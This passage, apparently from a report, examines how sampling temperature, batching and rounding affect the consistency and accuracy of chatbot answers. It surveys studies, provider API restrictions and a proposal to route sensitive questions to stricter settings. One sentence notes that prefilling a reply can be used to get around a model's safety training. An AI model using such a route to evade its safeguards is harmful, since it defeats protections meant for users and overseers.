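Corrections are rare enough that this method slows generation only slightly. In a test with a changing load, more than half of the requests needed no correction. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% less than normal. However, the speed tests used only one small model, and in the current prototype each check briefly pauses all the other requests.

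Selective checking suits the proposal for sensitive questions, because a company could require repeatable answers about elections or medicines without requiring them on other topics. But the benefit would be narrow, because repeatable arithmetic settles a near-tie the same way every time even if that way is wrong. It also guarantees the same answer only to the same prompt, so a user who words the question differently may still get a different answer. Joshi and colleagues, who argue for keeping randomness, consider exact repeatability the wrong goal.

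Answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. The "random" numbers used in sampling come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. With a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic, a chatbot at temperature 1 would give everyone who typed the same question the same reply. That reply would still be a single draw from many possible replies, and could be an unlucky one.

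### How much variation remains at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and ran each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They calculated two agreement rates. The rate for raw text is the share of questions on which all ten replies were identical, character for character. The rate for extracted answers is the share on which all ten chose the same option, however they worded it.

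These are some of the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Question set | Same text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 runs | Correct in every run | Correct in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 89.0% |
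| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% |

The gap between the two agreement rates shows that much of the variation was only in the wording. On logical deduction, GPT-4o worded its replies differently on most questions but almost always chose the same option. On college mathematics, its choices changed too. For 44% of those questions, it was right in some runs and wrong in others, even though the settings were meant to remove randomness.

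These rates are strict because a single different reply in ten runs counts as disagreement. If each run had a 2% chance of differing from the usual answer, all ten runs would agree on only about 82% of questions (0.98^10), close to the figure for European history. Two users asking one of those history questions would therefore usually have received the same answer.

Total scores varied less than single answers, but the best and worst of ten runs still differed by up to 15 percentage points across the models and question sets. Atil and colleagues could not prove what caused the changes because they could not see inside the companies' services. But when they ran the smallest of their models, Llama 3 8B, on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, its output no longer varied. That result fits the batch explanation, as does their finding that longer replies were less stable, since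 every extra token is another chance of a near-tie.

The models in that test are several generations old and answered without long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested newer models that reason at length. They ran four small open-weight models under greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two kinds of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16. In FP32, which is precise to about seven decimal digits, the standard deviation was zero.

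The 9-point figure overstates the instability because the competition has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer adds more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. The length of its replies to the same competition problem still varied widely, with an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for a chat model of the same size that does not write out long working.

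Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 to save memory but does the calculations in FP32. The extra digits make a rounding error less likely to exceed the gap between two tokens' scores. The order of the additions can still vary, so fewer answers change, but some still may.

If arithmetic alone can move answers this much, lowering the temperature may achieve less than its supporters expect. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of getting a model to reason, such as having it explore and rate many partial solutions, and repeated each test 30 times at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Total scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. The researchers conclude that random sampling does not explain the instability they measured.

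That is strong evidence against relying on temperature in systems that take many steps, but weaker evidence about a chatbot's short reply to a factual question. Some of the reasoning methods make random choices that a temperature of zero does not turn off, and small differences can grow when a method calls the model many times. The researchers name these random choices, batching and other features of the companies' services as possible causes, but did not test them separately. They also compared total scores, which do not show how often the answer to any one question changed.

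In the same study, asking reasoning models to think harder did not make their scores steadier either. Better judgement of partial solutions did help on a number puzzle where software can check each step exactly. Replacing the model's own ratings of those partial solutions with correct ones raised scores and made them less variable.

### An election season at temperature zero

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models ran at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, and had no web access, which ruled out news during the campaign. In theory, their answers should have changed only when a company updated its model.

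Like the bird flu audit, the study used software to compare the meaning of answers, measuring how far each one was from the model's average answer to that question. For the models without web access, the measurements jumped on three dates and then stayed at their new level. Only the jump on 2 October had a known cause. OpenAI had moved the name "gpt-4o" to a newer version of the model. Requesting a fixed version of the model, the second step in the test order, would have prevented that jump.

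The jump on 3 September is stranger because it affected several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers had requested fixed versions of at least two of the Claude models, so an ordinary update is unlikely to explain it. The two companies are also unlikely to have changed their models on the same day by coincidence. Something common to all the queries, such as the researchers' own software, is a more plausible cause, and the study records a change of Perplexity model on that date. But the researchers did not identify the cause.

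In their example, the change was also slight. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically responded to requests for vote shares by saying it was impossible to predict them accurately. Afterwards, it apologised before declining in much the same terms.

Between the jumps, the answers also fluctuated from day to day, more for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. When the researchers asked Gemini about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's prospects, one answer began with his approval ratings and the investigation into his son's business dealings. An answer on a later day listed classified documents, his age and the economy. Neither answer reflected new events, but they would have given voters different lists of his weaknesses.

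The researchers called this movement unexplained, and ruled out randomness inside the models because the temperature was zero. The work on batches undermines that reasoning, since a change in the number of other users could have tipped near-ties and produced the same movement. The researchers asked each version of a question only once a day, so their data cannot confirm this. Several runs within a few minutes would have helped to distinguish batch effects, which can appear between runs a minute apart, from a model update, which normally changes answers from one date onwards.

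The study's comparison with web search is less informative. Models with search often varied more than the same models without it, as one would expect if they found different pages. But the researchers ran most of the search versions at a temperature of 0.1 instead of zero, so the extra variation could have come from either the search or the temperature. They also cut off every reply after 128 tokens. Many of the search versions had only restated the question by then, which made their answers look more alike than full replies would have.

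## Choosing the settings, where the service still allows it

Cen and colleagues could run eight models at temperature zero in 2024 because the companies' APIs accepted that setting. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each withdrawn it from some of their newest models. Anyone who wants to lower randomness on sensitive questions therefore first needs to find out who can still change the setting.

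### Who controls the randomness

The company that runs a chatbot has the most control over its settings. OpenAI operates the software that picks ChatGPT's tokens, so it can choose any temperature, even a different one for each question, regardless of the limits it sets for outside developers.

A developer who builds on another company's model, such as a news site adding a question-and-answer service about an election, can change only the settings that the API offers. People who run an open-weight model on their own chips control everything, including the batch sizes and number formats that cause the rounding differences. Customers who rent such a model keep some of that control. For example, EmpirioLabs, which sells access to Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, lets customers set the temperature from 0 to 2 and adjust top-p. It describes a temperature of 0 as deterministic, which is true only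 if its chips also repeat their arithmetic exactly.

Ordinary users normally have no temperature control. They can pick a model, sometimes choose how long it reasons, and ask again.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

Developers using OpenAI's models choose a "reasoning effort", which sets how much working the model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never accept a custom temperature. Astra has had this restriction since its release on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

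The same rule also blocks access to token probabilities, which Fu and colleagues suggested using to spot near-ties from a single run. An auditor of a reasoning model therefore loses this check as well as control over the temperature.

Anthropic is stricter, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k altogether. Some values produce an error. Anthropic had removed the settings before it released Claude Opus 4.8. Developers also can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.2, which rules out an exception like OpenAI's.

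Google withdrew the settings in stages. Its *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0, and *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* extended this advice to top-p and top-k. The controls also began to disappear from view around then. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users asked for them back, and one pointed out that the API still accepted temperature and top-p.

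The next model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, came out on 21 July 2026 and ended support for custom temperature, top-p and top-k values, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. The change applies to all later Gemini releases, and Google plans to make future generations return an error when these values are set. Developers moving to Gemini 3.8 Flash must also remove the settings, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The rule should also cover Gemini 4. For the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list three "thinking levels", Google's name for reasoning effort.

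| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not accepted | Adjustable, but never off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Accepted only with reasoning off | Adjustable, can be off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | To be left out; some values cause an error | Five levels, never off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored without an error | Four levels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | To be removed | Three levels |
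| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | Accepted | Depends on who runs it |

A service that ignores a setting is riskier than one that rejects it, because no error appears. Suppose a developer runs an election chatbot on Gemini 3.5 Flash at temperature zero and then switches to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The chatbot keeps working, but its answers are now sampled at 1.0. A researcher could make the same mistake and publish results "at temperature zero" that came from ordinary sampling. A simple check is to ask for an unconventional cat name twenty times with the temperature set to zero and twenty times without setting it. If the names vary just as widely both times, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

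Google lists the defaults for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. These settings offer a little protection. In the biological-weapons example, "No" and "There" have a combined probability of 0.90, which is below 0.95, so top-p keeps "Yes" as well, and one reply in ten still begins with it. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.04, the other two would total 0.96 and top-p would remove it. The fixed cut-off can therefore block a false opening only if its probability is 5% or less.

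### The reasons given, and the objections

Google is the only one of the three to give a reason in these guides. It said it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature of 1.0, and warned that lower settings could cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Pipis and colleagues also found loops in open-weight reasoning models at low temperature. The model's reasoning was probably trained on text sampled at about 1.0, so a lower setting creates conditions that were rare in training.

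The warning is less convincing for a short factual question, which needs little reasoning. But a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before almost every answer, and the same temperature normally applies to both. A company could sample the reasoning at 1.0 and then switch to greedy decoding for the answer, since the software can change the temperature between any two tokens. That should avoid most loops, but most of the variation would remain. If the reasoning reaches a false conclusion in one run out of ten, the answer will usually repeat it.

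Developers objected to Google's change. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, an anonymous developer argues that customer-service bots in finance, health care and law need low temperatures because the law can require consistent answers in those fields. The developer also complains that Google didn't give adequate notice, and proposes giving verified, paying customers the full range of settings. One person who replied had begun moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that still accepts temperature and top-p.

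Some of these arguments are overstated. Rounding differences can change answers even at temperature zero, which the developer treats as a guarantee of reproducible output. The post also describes Google as the only major provider to remove the settings and says Claude Opus 4.8 offers full control over them, which Anthropic's guide contradicts.

The objection about research is stronger. Safety researchers need to vary the temperature to learn how it affects a model's behaviour. Nobody outside Google can now do this with Gemini 3.6 Flash, so outsiders cannot test whether less randomness reduces that model's falsehoods about the war in Ukraine. They can run the test on open-weight models, or on some OpenAI models with reasoning off, but the results may not apply to the systems most people use.

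### What developers can still adjust

Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends other ways to make output more predictable, including setting the thinking level. More reasoning could help if the model checks its first guess and reaches the same conclusion every time, but it could also hurt because longer reasoning involves more random draws, any of which could lead to an error. Google gives no measurements to support the advice, and Potamitis and colleagues found that asking models to think harder did not make their scores steadier. The thinking level is a setting for quality, speed and cost, and its effect on consistency needs testing for each model.

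The same guide suggests structured output, in which the developer specifies a form that every answer must fit, such as a field that can hold only "Yes" or "No". This makes the format predictable but not the content, and it can make a wrong answer more likely. If the software enforces the form by deleting "There" from the biological-weapons example and rescaling the other two tokens, the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.14 (0.10 / 0.70), because the form has removed one of the two ways to give a correct answer. A third option, such as "No evidence", would restore it.

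System instructions, the hidden directions a developer places before the user's question, look more useful. Google advises writing explicit rules into them to improve determinism. Unlike temperature, they change the scores. Suppose an instruction to follow the findings of international inspectors raises the score of "No" by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The exponentials go from 6, 3 and 1 to about 44, 3 and 1, and the probability of "Yes" drops from 10% to about 2%. Halving the temperature instead would lower it by nearly the same amount.

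But an instruction can also change which token is on top, which temperature can never do. If "Yes" had started as the favourite, a strong enough instruction could have put "No" ahead of it. Instructions also suit questions with uncertain answers. A developer can tell the model to give casualty figures as a range and to name the source of each estimate, so that replies agree without hiding the uncertainty. The weakness is that someone has to write a good rule beforehand, and the model may not always follow it. (A company can go further and store reviewed answers to common questions.)

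Fixing the seed is a poorer substitute, since it can repeat an unlucky draw. Google's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* (the Japanese version of its page on generation settings) gives sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash that sets the seed to 5 and the temperature to 0. Decoding is greedy at that temperature, so there is no random draw for the seed to fix. The example also seems inconsistent with Google's advice to leave that model's temperature unchanged.

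Developers could once also "prefill" a reply, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. Beginning every answer about a known false story with "There is no evidence" would have fixed the opening token directly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both return an error if a developer tries to prefill a reply. A plausible reason is that prefilling can also be used to get around a model's safety training.

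Developers can still choose which model answers, but the version closest to the public product keeps changing. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the latest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaced the model behind it in June, August and October 2026. These changes make "chat-latest" a poor choice for developers who want stable answers, but auditors who want to study what the public sees have to accept them.

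### Stricter settings for sensitive questions only

The proposal from Makhortykh and colleagues would leave poems and holiday ideas alone, so a company needs a way to recognise sensitive questions. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The company lists the subjects it considers sensitive and collects examples of questions about them, along with ordinary questions that use similar words.
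2. The classifier reads each new question and gives it a score for how likely it is to be sensitive.
3. Questions above a chosen score go to stricter settings, such as a lower temperature, tighter instructions and a fixed model version. The rest get the normal settings.
4. Staff regularly check a random sample from both groups, because mistakes among the unflagged questions would otherwise stay invisible.

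Most of the parts already exist. In October 2026, OpenAI released a Decisions API, which quickly turns text into answers of a fixed type and could serve as the classifier. Anthropic already does something similar for safety. Classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block some requests, such as those in a category called "bio", and a developer can have most of these retried automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If the switch happens in the middle of a conversation, the second model cannot read Fable's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the first reply may be slower and cost more.

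A developer also needs a model that can answer the flagged questions at a lower temperature. If the best model's temperature is fixed, the developer has to use a different model or turn reasoning off, and either may make the answers worse. Suppose the best model gives false answers to 3% of sensitive questions at its fixed temperature, and a smaller open-weight model does so for 8% at temperature zero. Sending those questions to the smaller model would make the answers steadier but more than double the number of false ones. Only the company that runs the best model can avoid this trade-off, because it can lower that model's temperature.

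If a service receives 1,000,000 questions, of which 50,000 are sensitive, a classifier that catches 90% of the sensitive ones flags 45,000 and misses 5,000. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 950,000, another 19,000 questions get the stricter settings unnecessarily. About 30% of the flagged questions are then ordinary, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary questions.

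| Situation (invented figures) | Sensitive questions missed | Ordinary questions restricted | Share of flagged questions that are sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 sensitive; catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 5,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| Same questions, lower threshold; catches 98%, wrongly flags 8% | 1,000 | 76,000 | 39% |
| Only 10,000 sensitive; catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |

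Lowering the threshold catches more sensitive questions but restricts many more ordinary ones. That does no harm to someone who asks for the date of a battle, but someone who asks for a short story set in wartime Kyiv may get much the same story as everyone else who asks. In the last row, the company restricts only a narrow subject, such as one state's election. Sensitive questions are then rare, so most of the flagged questions are ordinary ones flagged by mistake.

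The benefit depends on whether the model's most likely answer is true. Suppose every sensitive question is like the original biological-weapons example, where the false answer appears in 10% of replies at T = 1 and 2% at T = 0.5. Without routing, 50,000 questions produce 5,000 false answers. With routing, the 45,000 flagged questions are answered at T = 0.5 and produce 900 false answers, while the 5,000 missed ones produce 500, for a total of 1,400. In the reversed example, where "Yes" is the most likely answer, routing raises the number of false answers from 30,000 to 38,100, and the 5,000 missed questions produce fewer false answers than they would have if the classifier had flagged them.

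A classifier would also have to separate questions of fact from questions of values. One trained only to recognise questions about the war in Ukraine would flag both "Did Ukraine stage the Bucha massacre?" and "Should Ukraine give up territory for peace?", but less randomness suits only the first. Separating the two kinds is harder than recognising the subject because many real questions mix them.

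A classifier will probably do worse on new subjects, because it learns from examples that people have already collected. Few people outside Ukraine had heard of Bucha before the spring of 2022, and a classifier trained earlier would probably not have flagged a question about the town as sensitive. Rumours also spread fastest and fact-checks are scarcest in the early days of an event, so the classifier would tend to fail when it was most needed. Staff can add new names within hours, but only if someone notices they are missing.

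Other languages pose a similar problem, since companies often have fewer labelled examples in them, and loaded terms do not always translate directly. A company would have to measure the catch rate in each language separately to find such gaps, because the overall rate can be high even when the rate in one language is low. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 sensitive questions are in Ukrainian or Russian, and the classifier catches 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. It still catches 90% overall, but 4,000 of its 5,000 misses are questions in those two languages.

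Better detection may not be enough in those languages either. Only a quarter of Gemini's Russian answers to the Ukraine questions matched the baseline in 2024, and a lower temperature could make it repeat the errors more consistently.

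## Testing whether lower randomness makes answers more accurate

Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often. Accuracy therefore rises on questions where that answer is right and falls on questions where it is wrong, so the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

The arithmetic is simplest when the whole answer is one token. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. At T = 1, the right answer has a probability of 0.7 on question A and 0.4 on question B. Setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The right answer to A rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, while the right answer to B falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. Greedy decoding raises the probability of the right answer to 1 on A and lowers it to 0 on B.

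| Probability of the right answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Question B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Greedy decoding barely changes average accuracy, but it makes the answer to each question either always right or always wrong. At T = 1, 40% of people who ask question B get the right answer, while under greedy decoding none do. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can miss this change.

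Lowering the temperature can make a right answer more likely even when its probability is below 0.5, if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and three different wrong answers have 0.2 each. At T = 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 0.57, and greedy decoding picks it every time. A model that is unsure of a date may spread its errors over many dates, but when a false story circulates in one version, the errors are more likely to all be the same answer, as on question B.

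With longer answers, the most common answer can also change as the temperature falls. In the earlier example of a reply that opens with "Yes" (0.40), "No" (0.35) or "There" (0.25), the model denies the false claim in 60% of replies at T = 1, 54% at T = 0.5, 38% at T = 0.2 and none under greedy decoding. The false answer becomes the more common one below a temperature of about 0.38. A company that tested only T = 0.5 would see a small loss of accuracy and might not expect the answer to reverse further down. (Sampling several replies and taking the majority answer would usually give the denial.)

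### Exam questions

Renze and Guven (2024) ran a well-known early experiment, reported in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, law, medicine and mathematics. The models answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question exam.

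No model's average accuracy changed significantly between temperatures of 0 and 1. On the 1,000-question exam, the p-value was 0.40, so differences at least that large would appear about 40% of the time even if temperature had no effect. As the temperature rose above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

Results on individual questions did change with temperature. When the researchers split the long exam by subject, scores on a law-school reasoning test and a mathematics test differed significantly between temperatures. They traced this to T = 0, where the ten attempts at a question tended to be all right or all wrong. From T = 0.1 upwards the results were more mixed, but the average for each exam stayed about the same. The table above shows this pattern.

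Scores on individual questions also generally clustered near 0% and 100%. GPT-3.5 and the other models were consistently right or consistently wrong on many questions, so changing the temperature could have little effect on their accuracy on those questions.

Renze and Guven recommend a temperature of zero for solving problems, because it makes answers more repeatable without lowering average accuracy. But their experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Most models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and 100 questions were too few to tell whether this was due to chance. Their statistical test also made small changes harder to detect, because it treated the questions at each temperature as separate samples even though they were the same questions every time.

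La Rosa (2026) tested newer models in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* and found that added randomness reduced accuracy much more in some models than in others. Thirteen open-weight models answered 50 school mathematics problems and 50 harder exam questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Between 0.7 and 1.3, accuracy on the harder questions fell by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven.

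At a temperature of 1.3, the six fragile models lost accuracy because more of their replies ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. They did not give more wrong answers, so the high randomness was breaking their replies rather than making them choose believable falsehoods.

La Rosa also tested cut-offs such as top-p and top-k. In the six models with stable accuracy that were tested this way, no cut-off clearly improved on plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although with so few questions the true gain could have been as high as 9. A company whose chatbot already works well at a normal temperature therefore has little reason to expect cut-offs alone to make its answers more accurate.

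### Facts recalled from memory

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on open general-knowledge questions, which are closer in format than multiple-choice questions to what someone would ask a chatbot about a war. They asked the questions ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2, without giving the models any documents. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, in some cases by more than 60%, and the researchers present this as evidence against Renze and Guven.

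However, they had kept only questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. In the two-question example, this selection would keep question A, where accuracy drops from 1 to 0.70 as T rises from 0 to 1, and discard question B, where it climbs from 0 to 0.40. As intended, the experiment shows how reliably models still give those correct answers at higher temperatures, but it does not show that a temperature of zero makes answers more accurate overall.

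A test from August 2026 avoids this problem. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. One question is what cause of death Pakistani officials first announced for Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister killed in 2007. Some sources reported a fractured skull and others a gunshot wound to the neck. A model gets full credit only if it gives every verified account and adds nothing false. None of the 32 models tested gave both accounts of Bhutto's death.

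The researchers ran four open-weight models at T = 1 and T = 0 and kept everything else the same:

| Model | Gave all accounts, T = 1 | Gave all accounts, T = 0 | Gave none or a wrong one, T = 1 | Gave none or a wrong one, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

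The largest change in full credit was 0.46 percentage points, or five questions out of 1,094. Outright failures became slightly rarer in three models and slightly more common in Gemma. At both temperatures, more than half of all replies gave one account and left out another.

This is the closest of these experiments to the proposal for sensitive subjects. Its questions resemble the one about Russian casualties, where a good answer gives a range and its sources. Removing the randomness did not make the models better at giving such answers. But each model answered each question only once per temperature, so the averages cannot show how many questions a model would always answer well or always answer badly once the randomness was removed.

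### Answers taken from documents

Chatbots with web search draw on the pages they find as well as on memory. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on answering questions from documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so Roig knew every correct answer and no model could have seen the facts in training.

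Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required the model to count or compare facts across several. A third group asked about things the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Each set of documents totalled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, and not every model could handle the longer sets.

Roig then counted which temperature gave the best result in each of 90 combinations of model, document length and type of chip:

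| Measure | T = 0 was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |

Roig concludes that a temperature of zero is not always best, and that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The second claim is misleading because the table compares T = 0 with three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would come first by chance in about a quarter of the combinations. It came first in 47% on fabrication and 60% on overall accuracy. The counts favour zero on every measure, although they are not fully independent because the same models appear several times.

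The differences were also small. With 32,000 tokens of documents, a model's overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. Some of the temperature differences may be noise, because one model fabricated answers at rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers with the same kind of chip, both at T = 0.

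Choosing a better model would do much more to prevent fabrication than adjusting the temperature. Even when Roig picked the most favourable temperature for each model, at 32,000 tokens the best model fabricated an answer to 1.2% of the questions about missing things, and the median model to about 25%.

The study has limits as a guide to sensitive questions. Its documents came from templates and agreed with one another, unlike news reports from a war. It tested only open-weight models, and only in English. Roig also works for Kamiwaza AI and wrote the study with business users in mind.

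Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, used real text. They wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, then made copies of the excerpts with invented names, numbers and dates. All nine of their models answered less accurately on the invented versions. To check that this gap was not a quirk of greedy decoding, they tested two of the models at three temperatures and averaged three runs at each setting above zero:

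| Model and text | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, real facts | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, invented facts | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, real facts | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, invented facts | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

In every row, accuracy falls by a total of 0.7 to 1.2 points as the temperature rises. This fits the small advantage for T = 0 in Roig's results. The gap between real and invented facts stays at about three points throughout, so removing randomness did not make the models less dependent on familiar content.

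Temperature affects some models more than others. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for matching a reference answer changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. But the score of Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

Overall accuracy can also stay steady while accuracy on one skill changes a lot. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models handle missing information correctly. A claim missing from a list of facts is false if the list is complete, but unknown if it is incomplete. Overall accuracy differed by less than one point between T = 0 and T = 1 for four of the models. But on cases that test whether a model can switch between the two assumptions, DeepSeek Flash scored 9.6 points lower at T = 1 than at T = 0, and DeepSeek Pro scored 16.3 points lower.

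The difference between "there is no evidence that it happened" and "it did not happen" matters for sensitive questions. Lower randomness may help some models make this distinction, which general accuracy scores barely measure.

### Endless loops

The clearest cost of a low temperature in Roig's study was looping, where a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. These are some of the rates:

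| Model and length of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |

Roig reports in the summary that loops were up to 48 times more common at T = 0 than at T = 1. That ratio comes from GLM 4.7, which rarely looped at either setting. The ratio for Llama 3.1 8B was only about 7, but it looped in 120 more replies per 1,000 at T = 0 than at T = 1, compared with 25 more for GLM 4.7.

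Document length made a large difference. With 32,000 tokens, most models hardly ever looped at any temperature. A chatbot that answers from a few short web pages therefore runs less risk than one that reads a long official inquiry. Roig counted every reply that reached the length limit as a loop, which could include some that were long but coherent. La Rosa had an AI model label a sample of such replies, and it labelled all those from Llama 3.1 8B at T = 0.7 as coherent text cut off by the limit.

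Loops can reduce accuracy directly. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model compressed to two bits per parameter to save memory. When the temperature rose from T = 0 to T = 0.6, the share of replies that looped fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. An 8-billion-parameter version compressed in the same way looped in almost every reply at both temperatures.

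For a user with a sensitive question, a fluent but false answer is more dangerous than one that repeats itself in a loop, which is annoying but easy to recognise. Some false answers appear at every temperature.

### Why learned falsehoods survive

Decoding settings act only after the model has scored the possible tokens, and temperature never changes which token is most likely. On question B, the right answer is 0.67 times as likely as the wrong one at T = 1. This ratio falls to 0.44 at T = 0.5 and rises to 0.82 at T = 2, but no temperature can raise it above 1, and high temperatures also make nonsensical output more likely.

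Cut-offs cannot help either, because they only remove tokens. If the right answer has a probability of 0.04 and a false one has 0.96, a top-p of 0.95 removes the right answer. So when the answer is a single token, no decoding setting can make the right answer the most likely one if the model has learned to favour a false one.

The answer a model is most likely to give depends partly on how often that answer appeared in its training data. Pan and colleagues counted the web documents that supported each of the conflicting accounts in their questions. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, the share of models giving all the accounts was about 15 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, but it fits the way models learn. A correction that appears in few documents may never become the most likely answer, especially in a language where the false version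 dominates.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) left temperature out of their methods for reducing false output, arguing that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. The researchers, who work for the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, did not test this claim.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Too Consistent to Detect*, where they compared a model's greedy reply to a question with 15 replies sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 gave the same wrong answer, they called it a self-consistent error. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may therefore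 be ones that lower randomness cannot remove.

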